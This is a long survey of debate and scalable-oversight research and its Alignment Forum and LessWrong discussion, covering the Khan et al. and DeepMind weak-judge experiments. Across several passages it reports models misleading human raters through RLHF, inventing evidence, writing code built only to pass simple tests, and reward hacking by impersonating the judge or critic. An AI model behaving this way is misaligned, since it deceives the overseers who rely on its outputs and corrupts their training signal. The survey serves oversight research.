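# Debate and scalable oversight research on the Alignment Forum in 2024

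## The oversight problem and the experiments before 2024

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems accurately when they are more capable than the person or model supervising them. In 2024 several groups tested whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger AI, and much of the discussion of their results took place on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. The Alignment Forum opened in 2018 as a place for a vetted group of researchers to discuss how to align powerful AI with human values. According to its *Welcome & FAQ!*, every post and comment there also appears automatically on LessWrong, a more open forum run by the same team, and Alignment Forum members can promote LessWrong posts and comments to the Alignment Forum.

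The problem starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model toward outputs with high predicted ratings. This works well as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No human rater could reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or whether it is safe to run. The ratings would then depend on how good the code looks, and a model trained on them would learn to write code that looks good.

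In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models, of seven billion parameters, to answer reading questions and write programs, and asked people to mark the outputs right or wrong before and after RLHF. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, while correctness barely changed. Approval of wrong outputs rose by 24 points for reading and 18 for programming. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence for wrong answers, and to write faulty programs that still passed the few simple tests people tend to run. The raters were hurried rather than outclassed, with three minutes per question and ten per program, but the effect on the training signal is the same.

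Scalable oversight is meant to repair that signal by using AI to help the supervisor, but the supervisor has no independent reason to trust the AI.

### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed to address the trust problem by having two AIs debate each other. Both see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximize its probability of winning. The purpose of the debate is to supply a reward during training, and afterwards the AI can answer questions without debating.

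Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange follows one line of argument to a point small enough for the judge to check, so the judge doesn't have to weigh every reason for and against every destination. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii partway through, she loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to her opening claim.

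The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, the hope is that at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone) both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Training must also find such an equilibrium and stay near it. The paper treats the claim about lying as an empirical one that could be true in some settings and false in others.

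A result from complexity theory shows how much debate could achieve in principle. Suppose the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only moderately with the size of the question. Alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If a single AI gives it a solution to check, it can solve those in NP. If two debaters with unlimited computing power play optimally in front of it, it can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory and possibly an astronomical amount of time. For example, suppose one debater, Alice, states how many primes there are below a trillion and how many of them lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts is wrong too, and the other debater, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that half again, and they continue until they disagree about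 whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. This takes about forty steps.

Irving and his coauthors ran one small experiment, using a handwritten digit in place of the question and an image classifier in place of the human. Debaters who could see the whole image revealed a total of six pixels to the classifier, which raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Obfuscated arguments

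The theorem assumes debaters who can compute anything. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics problems. They found fixes for a series of tricks, such as evasive answers and words that changed meaning between rounds, but not for one in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument containing a fatal error. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the error is.

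They explain the structure with a debate over whether RSA-2048 has prime factors. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number known to be composite, although nobody had found its factors. The honest debater runs a test that shows the number is composite and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some value X and argues that the number has no prime factors because there are none below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these two claims must be false, but reliably saying which would amount to factoring the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof contains a mistake they can't locate. If the judge checks a sample of steps, every step of the honest argument holds up, but so does almost every step of the dishonest one.

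Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different. But they could build versions with hard-to-distinguish arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They concluded that debate might verify arguments too large for an unaided human, but that those arguments may still have to be small relative to the computation used in training. An expert's real reason for a belief is often short only when stated in the expert's own concepts, and it may be far too long for anyone to search for a flaw when it is spelled out in steps a layperson can check.

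The most developed reply came five years later, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), which changed the second debater's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. In the factoring case, Bob can put roughly even odds on each half of the argument, and Alice, who can't factor the number either, has no basis for calling either figure wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth, using not much more computation than she does, so that on average a dishonest Alice does not win.

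The drawback is that an honest Alice is sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not have a large effect on whether the main claim is true. A proof with a hundred independent steps, all of them necessary, is not stable, because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the whole to about 37%. Brown-Cohen and his coauthors accept that their protocol cannot tell true from false arguments of this kind and rejects both. Barnes and Christiano had wanted to separate long arguments that fail if any step fails from dishonest imitations of them. The new protocol gets its safety by giving up on that part of the problem, except where the prover can find another, stable argument for the same conclusion. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that broke the main theorem.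 Three of the coauthors found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper dates from July 2026.

### Baselines, asymmetries and a yardstick

These theorems don't establish whether debate helps actual judges, and testing that requires a baseline. The simplest is *direct question answering*, in which the judge answers without help from a stronger model. The other common baseline is *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer to a judge who may question it. In the standard version, the experimenter assigns that answer, which is wrong half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a judge who can't check the claims faces one persuasive expert who is deliberately dishonest in half the sessions. A real RLHF model may well be right more than half the time.

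The experiment also needs a gap between the debaters and the judge. Under *information asymmetry*, the debaters can read something the judge cannot. The judge is like a parent who was out of the room when a vase broke and hears two children give different accounts of it. Under *capability asymmetry*, everyone sees the same material but the debaters understand it better, as when a patient listens to two radiologists disagree about a scan all three can see.

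Researchers can easily create an information gap by hiding a text from the judge. A capability gap is closer to the situation that worries people, but it is harder to establish. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) relies on three indirect signs of a capability gap: the judges were not experts, the models were chosen by their benchmark scores, and the judges' accuracy was measured before any debate. The paper calls even this combination imperfect.

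To put results on a common scale, researchers use the performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues introduced for a different experiment, one in which a strong model learns from a weak model's labels:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{weak baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak baseline}}$$

The ceiling is the same system's performance with full information or fully correct labels. A PGR of 1 means the method closed the whole gap, and 0 means it did no better than the weak baseline.

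### Results up to the end of 2023

The first human experiments were discouraging. They used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to each question and to pick out supporting passages. Crowdworkers then had ninety seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. They did best when they saw the selected passages without the arguments, and worst with the story alone.

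One possible reason was that the two writers never answered each other. So Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of rebuttals. Judges who saw only the story and the quotations were right 74.8% of the time, and those who also read arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. In both studies, however, the judges could skim the story themselves, which gave them a fairly good alternative to relying on the arguments.

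Michael and colleagues did not let their judges read the story. The judges saw only what the debaters wrote, plus short quotations verified by the software. They could ask questions for as many rounds as they liked, but each round slightly lowered their score. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. The researchers also ran the same game with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, in place of the human debaters. The last column of the table gives the PGR calculated from their figures, with 50% as the weak baseline and the researchers' estimate of 92.5% as the ceiling. The baseline is 50% because the judges began close to even odds.

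| Who argued | Sessions | Judge accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, debate | 154 | 84% | 0.80 |
| Humans, consultancy | 96 | 74% | 0.56 |
| GPT-4, debate | 87 | 78% | 0.66 |
| GPT-4, consultancy | 76 | 80% | 0.71 |

With human debaters and consultants, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04). With GPT-4 there was no detectable difference, partly because GPT-4 was a poor liar. Judges were right 60% of the time when a human consultant was dishonest and 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant was, which was more often than when GPT-4 argued for the truth. As a debater, GPT-4 quoted little of the story and often repeated quotations.

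Michael and his coauthors read the table as a trend, and expect debate to get better and consultancy to get worse as debaters become more skilled. The mistakes they analyzed fit this. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after human consultancy, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a better liar would make that worse. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after human debate, the honest debater had missed evidence that a better one would have used. But the trend has only two points, and people differ from GPT-4 in more than skill. They also added the consultancy and GPT-4 conditions partway through the study, with a changing group of participants.

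At Anthropic, Ansh Radhakrishnan was trying to produce the skill through training. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, posted to the Forum, Radhakrishnan describes debaters built on the company's Claude 2 model arguing about QuALITY stories that the judge, also a version of Claude 2, could not see. In earlier attempts at the company, models had failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater now wrote a single opening statement without seeing the other's. Reinforcement learning rewarded whichever argument the judge preferred, while the judge was trained in parallel on the correct answers. Over fifty training steps, the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A blind judge, trained on the same questions without any arguments, stayed at about 67%.

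The debaters became more persuasive, as measured by Elo rating, a skill score computed from win rates. But the judge was not clearly more accurate when the debaters were stronger, and debate most needs that relationship if it is to keep working as AI improves. Radhakrishnan attributed the missing effect to the limits of the models of the time, and judged that the protocol "shows promise, in a simple and constrained setting." In the update, Radhakrishnan mainly recommended trying more tasks, including some with a capability asymmetry between debaters and judge, which he thought closer to the position supervisors will eventually be in. Hidden-text tasks seemed more likely to work with the models then available, and Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) kept using them in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

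## Khan et al.: persuasive debaters and a judge who cannot see the text

Khan and colleagues tested whether a judge becomes more accurate as AI debaters become better at winning. They built debaters of very different skill and had the same judges evaluate them. Their paper won a best paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and researchers often compare later debate experiments with it.

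### Stories, quotations and word limits

The questions came from the part of QuALITY that uses science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg. Most of the stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so the judges were unlikely to have read them. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly but fewer than half of those given 45 seconds got right. Each question had two possible answers, the right one and the wrong one that QuALITY's annotators considered the best distractor.

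Two AI debaters read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. In each round they wrote at the same time, seeing only the arguments from earlier rounds. Each debater could write up to 150 words per round and a consultant up to 300, so a judge read at most 900 words under either protocol. The limit mattered because model judges preferred longer arguments regardless of quality. Model judges also tended to favor the answer in a particular position, so each one decided every debate twice, with the order of the answers swapped.

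The judge could not see the story but had one check on the debaters, a program that compared each passage they marked as a quotation with the story and labeled it verified or unverified. The program ignored differences in punctuation and capitalization. Judges were told to trust only verified quotations. Without this tool, a debater could make up a version of the story in which its answer was right.

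Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered. A GPT-4-Turbo judge did worst when it read arguments without quotations, better when it read both, and best when it read quotations alone. Crowdworkers in the first QuALITY debate study had also done best with quotations alone. So much of debate's benefit in this design comes from showing the judge the right passages, and the surrounding prose mostly helps the debater who is wrong. The researchers kept the prose because it is more natural for people to read and closer to how people use language models.

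### Accuracy with model and human judges

The main comparison used GPT-4-Turbo for the debaters and consultants, and the model judge in the table is also GPT-4-Turbo.

| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question answering | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Judge can read the story | 92.5% | 89% (borrowed) |

For the model judge, the unrounded debate figure of 75.6% gives

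$$\text{PGR} = \frac{75.6 - 48}{92.5 - 48} = \frac{27.6}{44.5} \approx 0.62$$

Consultancy recovers only about 13% of the same gap. These figures come from the 47 questions used in the human trial. On a larger set of 400 questions, Khan and colleagues report a PGR of 60% for debate.

Khan et al. recruited 30 people for the human trial and kept 21, selecting them by how well they agreed with one another and explained their choices, without using the correct answers. The 21 judges made 953 judgements. Some could question the debaters between rounds, which made no difference to accuracy in debate. The judges' confidence helped predict their accuracy. Discarding debate verdicts given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%. In 67% of the wrong verdicts after debate, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly, which suggests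 that better debaters would help. Michael and colleagues had seen a similar weakness in human debaters.

The human ceiling needs more caution because Khan and colleagues took the 89% from the original QuALITY study instead of having people read the stories and answer the questions. That figure describes annotators working on the whole hard subset. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every unhurried reader got right, so they expected the true ceiling to be higher. Raising the ceiling from 89% to 100% lowers the PGR for human judges from 0.97 to 0.70. The human baseline also came from a separate batch of 24 questions. Debate's ten-point lead over consultancy is more reliable, because the same judges produced both figures on the same 47 questions.

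### How persuasiveness was measured

Khan and colleagues used *best-of-N* to vary debaters' skill without training them. A model writes N candidate arguments for its next turn. A second model, without access to the story, estimates how likely the judge is to side with each candidate over a placeholder in which the opponent only insists that it is right. The highest-rated argument goes into the debate. The strongest debater was GPT-4-Turbo with N = 16, and raising N to 32 brought no further gain. The researchers also had models criticize and rewrite their arguments, which helped less.

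They then ran a tournament among twenty debaters and converted the win rates into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the probability that the first one wins is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141, on a scale where Claude 2.1 without any selection of arguments has 0. With that lead, it should win $1/(1+10^{-141/400})$, or about 69%, of debates between the two. The debaters argued both sides of each question, so being assigned the easier answer gave no advantage. Calculating the rating requires only the judge's verdicts, not the correct answers, so a developer could train a model to raise this rating on questions whose answers nobody knows, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

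The central finding is that the judge was more accurate when debaters had higher ratings on this blind measure of skill, as tested in debates on fresh questions between two copies of the same model. Khan and colleagues also rated each debater separately on the right side and the wrong side. Debaters were more persuasive on the right side, and the gap widened as their overall rating rose. By contrast, selecting more persuasive arguments helped consultants most when they were wrong, and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that chat models already argue well for true answers and badly for false ones, so searching for better arguments leaves more room for improvement on the false side.

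Some of the contrast may come from the judge. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, lead author of the 2023 human study, said the model judge was too easy for consultants to exploit and believed them about 90% of the time. Because the consultant is wrong half the time, a judge who always believes the consultant scores exactly 50%, and 54% is not far above that.

There is little evidence that the trend holds for human judges. In an additional experiment, people judged debates by two weaker models, rated 79 and −60. They were less accurate than with GPT-4-Turbo, consistent with the trend, but their accuracy was about the same for both weaker models, even though the models' ratings differed by 139 points. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them.

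### Tasks without a hidden text

According to an appendix, the researchers tested debate without hidden text before settling on QuALITY. They used GPT-4 as both debaters and judge on ten standard benchmarks. On nine of them, the judge did worse than a single model using the best of several ordinary prompting methods. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the debaters didn't know enough to make a persuasive case for either answer. Claude 2, a weaker judge, also gained nothing from hearing GPT-4 argue about general-knowledge questions.

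Khan and colleagues think the judge's reasoning was the limiting factor in the second case. They also found that models assigned a false answer in subjects such as mathematics often conceded or admitted to errors in their own argument. This makes the judge look more accurate than it would with a more determined debater. QuALITY largely avoids the problem because a long story nearly always contains a passage that seems to support the wrong answer.

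### The discussion on LessWrong

Commenting on the paper's LessWrong post, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research liked the paper but found its abstract overstated. The abstract said that debate consistently helps models and humans answer questions, without mentioning that this was on one dataset with a hidden text. Greenblatt considered that a narrow domain and had heard of negative results elsewhere. Co-author Dan Valentine agreed that other domains needed testing, promised to add caveats to the abstract, and pointed out that the team had tested its headline trend only on QuALITY.

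Khan and colleagues kept that promise in the final version of the paper, which they posted in July 2024. It limits the claim to "the QuALITY comprehension task" and adds that the judges are otherwise as capable as the debaters. Both changes closely follow the wording Greenblatt had proposed. The paper's entry in the ICML proceedings still has the broad sentence.

Another commenter wanted the title changed, at least from "leads" to "led", because they worried that people working on AI governance would conclude from it that persuasive AI is good for truth in general. Greenblatt disagreed, arguing that titles have little room for caveats and that abstracts matter more. The title stayed the same.

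Valentine did not regard the failed experiments as strong evidence against debate, since they took only a few weeks and involved no training. He proposed that once a GPT-5-generation model existed, someone should have it debate in front of GPT-4, with all information visible, on tasks where the new model was much better. He would change his mind about debate if GPT-4 did no better than it did alone.

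None of the studies discussed here included exactly that test, but the closest one had mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had models solve programming and visual logic problems, and a weaker judge who saw the problem and the solution decided whether the solution was correct. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings and had no detectable effect in the other two. With Opus 4.6 debating and Opus 4.5 judging, for instance, the gain was 15.7 points on an F1 score, which balances performance on correct and incorrect solutions. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

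In the study described in the LessWrong post *When does debate help a weak judge*, however, the critic was free to agree with the solution. A commenter objected that this was a grader with some extra scaffolding, not an adversarial debate, and the researchers accepted that their format was not adversarial. The study therefore does not show what happens when a debater is determined to win.

In the discussion of Khan et al., one reader was surprised that "more persuasive" meant choosing among a few samples, because they had expected training against the judge. Someone replied that best-of-N is a good approximation of reinforcement learning. Another commenter said this holds only for moderate amounts of training, and that real training would optimize much harder. There was also an objection to how the main result was interpreted. Models trained to be helpful and honest might argue badly for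 false answers because their training discourages it, and the true answer would then win for a reason that has little to do with debate. The authors called this a major limitation. They had tried GPT-4 without that training, but it could barely follow the instructions.

Valentine wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if debaters who know their judge is a language model used strange adversarial strategies that broke the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. He would attribute this more to the weakness of current models than to debate itself.

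### Debaters trained to win

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) ran the closest test of the claim with actual training in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They kept QuALITY and the hidden story, and trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on debates against itself. The model wrote two speeches for the same side, and training moved it toward the one that did better, as measured by the judge's confidence at the end of each debate. For the judge, they fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts because the ordinary version sided with the consultant 72% of the time. As the debaters improved, the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). Training consultants produced no such rise, so the contrast between the two protocols held with trained models and a judge that was harder to mislead.

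Arnesen and colleagues also tried a stronger baseline called double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer from a separate consultant, and neither consultant has seen the other's case. This closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate, so most of debate's advantage came from the judge reading both sides rather than from rebuttal. But the judge did not become more accurate as the consultants in this format became more skilled. The trained debaters could also be formulaic. In a sample transcript, both open their rebuttals with almost the same sentence, accusing the other side of misinterpreting a character's words.

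Experiments in 2026 moved to a format without assigned answers. A *proposer* writes its own solution to a problem, a *critic* responds to it, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. Researchers now mainly measured whether the proposer's solutions improved, because people would use those solutions without a debate once training was over.

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026) used best-of-N as a low-compute preview of training. They evaluated each solution against up to fifty actual critiques, where Khan and colleagues had used a placeholder. On programming problems with no critic present, choosing the solutions the judge liked best made the proposer win more often but give correct solutions less often. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy. Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones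 made no measurable difference, so the benefit came from having a critic at all. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, and Gould and colleagues note that a longer search might give a different result.

When debaters were trained with reinforcement learning, skill at winning could do harm. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model as judge. The proposer's accuracy rose more than it did without a critic, but less than it did with training on the correct answers. The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly. In the longer version of the game, it first agreed that a solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge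 rejected more and more correct solutions. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which reward the critic only for rejections and give it the last word. The proposer still kept improving, which is encouraging, but the comparison comes from a single training run per protocol.

The prover-estimator protocol, designed to deal with obfuscated arguments, has also had problems in practice. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails* (2026), trained language models to play it on long reading tasks. The theory assumes that each side finds something close to its best response and that rewards reach the learning process undistorted. Both assumptions failed in their experiments.

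The most substantial training study so far is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), in which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human rater. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not trained during the experiment and voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic received the rest.

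Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The model was *reward hacking*, exploiting the judge's errors instead of solving more problems. It learned to impersonate the judge or the critic in comments, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. With a critic, reward hacking did not develop. The judge's verdicts matched the truth about as closely as before, and the proposer's accuracy held up after its peak.

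The peak accuracies were close, at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the correct answers. By their calculation, debate recovered 45% of the gap between the last two. Kenton and colleagues rightly attach more importance to accuracy lasting, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training. The result is weaker than Khan's, since the judge held steady under pressure that would otherwise have made it less accurate, whereas Khan's judge became more accurate as the debaters improved.

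This depended on restricting the critic. In early runs without a word limit, critiques kept getting longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic little room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limit, a critic told to act as an honest broker learned to quibble over the wording of problems, because it was rewarded for rejections regardless of its instructions. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models leads to judge hacking by default.

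They also tried showing the judge two independent solutions side by side and rewarding the preferred one, which led to faster reward hacking than judging one solution at a time. Seeing both sides had been nearly enough in Arnesen's experiment, where the text was hidden, but seeing two unopposed solutions gave no protection against reward hacking here.

In a further experiment they trained only the critic, using the correct answers. It learned to recognize wrong solutions fairly well when rewarded for its own verdict, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. Khan and colleagues had found that their debaters were the main limit on accuracy with human judges, but in this setting much of the difficulty was getting the judge to accept a correct argument.

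## The DeepMind study: weak models judging strong ones on nine tasks

Greenblatt's complaint about Khan's abstract, that the result came from one dataset with a hidden text, also applied to most earlier debate experiments. In July 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind posted a much broader test to the Alignment Forum, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They ran debate and consultancy on nine tasks, and in six of them the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

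### Nine tasks and four judges

The three tasks with a hidden text were QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about an article) and a version of the science test GPQA with source passages. In five other tasks, which covered general knowledge, grade-school mathematics, logic, common misconceptions and graduate-level science, all participants saw only the question. The ninth, MMMU, added images that all participants could see.

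Kenton and colleagues drew 128 questions from each task and reduced each to two options, the correct answer and a wrong answer picked at random. Khan's team had used the most tempting wrong answer, so the questions in the DeepMind study were probably easier for a judge working alone.

Gemini Pro 1.5 played all the debaters and consultants in the main experiments. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Pro 1.5 itself. Debates lasted three rounds, with both sides writing at the same time, and Pro 1.5 picked each argument as the most persuasive of four candidates. The study was inference-only, meaning the researchers prompted the models to play their roles but did not train them on the outcome. It still took about five million model calls.

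### Debate against the judge alone

Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task. Direct question answering was harder to beat. The table compares how each judge did after a debate with how it did answering alone, without the hidden text.

| Judge | Hidden text | No hidden text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) | not tested |
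| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) | not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | better | worse | no significant difference (p = 0.11) |

On the hidden-text tasks, every judge, even a weak model, did best when it could read the article itself. A debate between two stronger models quoting the article only partly made up for not seeing it.

For tasks without a hidden text, the two middle rows matter most, and they show one gain and one null result. Kenton and colleagues suspect that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments. Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so there was no capability gap. A single p-value of 0.037 among five comparisons is weak evidence, and they report "either small or no benefit."

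Cutting the debate from three rounds to one did not significantly affect accuracy, nor did letting the second debater see the first one's argument before replying. Using a single sample for each argument instead of best-of-4 did not substantially lower accuracy. The researchers called this a mildly negative sign, because best-of-N is supposed to give some indication of what training would do. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict tended to lower accuracy, if it had any effect. The researchers speculated that a weak judge's own reasoning leads it to disregard the better reasoning it is shown.

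Valentine had wanted to see whether the link between persuasiveness and accuracy held on other datasets, even where debate did not beat the judge answering alone. Kenton and colleagues checked this with five debaters of different strength that wrote only opening arguments. On hidden-text tasks, debaters with higher Elo ratings again made the judge more accurate. On tasks without hidden text, both the ratings and the judge's accuracy varied much less. The judge could work on those questions itself, so it depended less on the debaters' arguments.

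### Letting the AI choose its side

In ordinary use, an AI chooses its own answer rather than being assigned a wrong one half the time. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposed a version of consultancy in which the AI picks the answer it will defend and training rewards it for being convincing. After training, people accept whichever answer it picks. If true answers are easier to defend than false ones, even an AI that aims to deceive its supervisors has to give true answers to earn its reward.

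Roger argued that open consultancy could sometimes work better than debate. If the true answer is slightly easier to defend on average, but judges' reactions vary a great deal and the AI can't predict them, the outcome of any one debate is close to random. An open consultant would still do best by always arguing for the true answer, because that gives it better odds. Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy with training would beat debate on QuALITY.

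Kenton and colleagues tested an untrained version and added a counterpart, *open debate*, in which one debater defends the answer it would have given on its own and its opponent must defend the other. They reused existing transcripts, selecting those in which the assigned answer matched the one Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly. Those answers were right 88% of the time on tasks with hidden text, 84% on tasks without it and 71% on the image task.

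In open consultancy, the judges mostly agreed with the consultant, whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they agreed with the AI's choice less often. They were somewhat less accurate when the AI had chosen correctly and much more accurate when it had chosen incorrectly. Overall, the judges were no more accurate in open debate than in open consultancy, and they were less accurate on hidden-text tasks.

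An example with invented numbers shows why the overall figure can mislead. Suppose a model is right on 80 questions out of 100. A judge who always follows it scores 80% and catches none of its 20 errors. A second judge accepts 85% of the model's correct answers and rejects 50% of its wrong ones. The second judge's accuracy is

$$0.80 \times 0.85 + 0.20 \times 0.50 = 0.78$$

This is two points lower, but the second judge catches ten errors and is far more useful for training. The first judge rewards every answer alike, so the model can't learn from it which ones were wrong. The second rewards 85% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, so training on its rewards favors correct answers.

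The original plots for open consultancy contained an error. In the comments on *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Roger pointed out that the weaker judges would apparently have done better by just trusting the consultant. The team rechecked its code and found that the code had selected transcripts by the weak judge's preferred answer instead of the consultant's. The team posted corrected plots on 11 July, three days after the original post. In the corrected plots, weak judges in open consultancy were roughly as accurate as Pro 1.5 answering alone, which is about what they would score by deferring to it.

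### The dispute over what the study shows

Roger thought assigned consultancy was too weak a baseline and wanted debate researchers to use open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues partly agree. They write that consultancy is probably easy to beat because the consultant is wrong half the time. Debate's lead over consultancy on every type of task is therefore less informative than its mixed record against the judge alone.

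A researcher who had worked on the earlier consultancy experiments replied to Roger that the assignment is meant to help measure how much a judge learns from a procedure. If the AI is already right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, which leaves little room for one procedure to outperform another. The researcher also noted that a model trained through debate would choose its own answers, so open consultancy should be compared with an open form of debate. Roger accepted that assigned consultancy makes sense for researchers trying to get debate working, but not for those looking for the best way to use an untrusted expert.

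Akbir Khan disputed the premise that truth is easier to defend in consultancy. A model can write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who hears only one may well accept it. In a debate, the judge has to compare the two. Roger replied that such comparisons will probably matter for very capable AIs, but that only experiments can show when and on which tasks.

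Two years later, Julian Michael objected to the format of *When does debate help a weak judge* and argued for keeping the adversarial setting. Michael granted that open consultancy is in some ways the more realistic baseline, but thought scalable oversight research needs to test models that argue against each other. The disagreement is partly about which risk to measure. Open protocols show how often a judge catches a model's honest mistakes. They are less informative about a model that knows the answer and argues for the other one, which assigned roles try to imitate.

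Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter *AI #72*, criticized the study for not discussing computing costs. Mowshowitz got an estimate from Claude that a debate costs eight to ten times as much as asking the judge directly, before counting best-of-N or the higher price of the stronger models. Kenton replied that these are the costs of running a debate for every question, but a developer would normally need debates only during training.

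Mowshowitz's other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that Gemini Pro 1.5 was not trying to deceive anyone, so a judge as weak as Gemma could hardly do better than trust it. Trusting the model would fail badly if it were deceptive, which is when the judge matters most. Kenton thought this read too much into mixed, inference-only results, and said that in theory debate should help even when no model is deceptive. But the corrected results for open consultancy fit Mowshowitz's description well.

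The longest exchange under the Forum post was about whether such research reduces risk. One commenter feared that partial success with debate would make developers and governments overconfident and lead them to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Co-author Rohin Shah answered that the same reasoning would be grounds for rejecting most safety work in other fields, such as seat belts. They eventually traced their disagreement to whether technical work can do much to lower the risk without strong international coordination. The commenter thought it mostly could not, and wanted researchers to spend more effort on finding out how debate fails.

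### Training the judge

Kenton and colleagues suggested that the results on tasks without hidden text may have been weak because judging a debate is unfamiliar to language models, which developers train and select largely for answering questions. The researchers proposed fine-tuning the judge.

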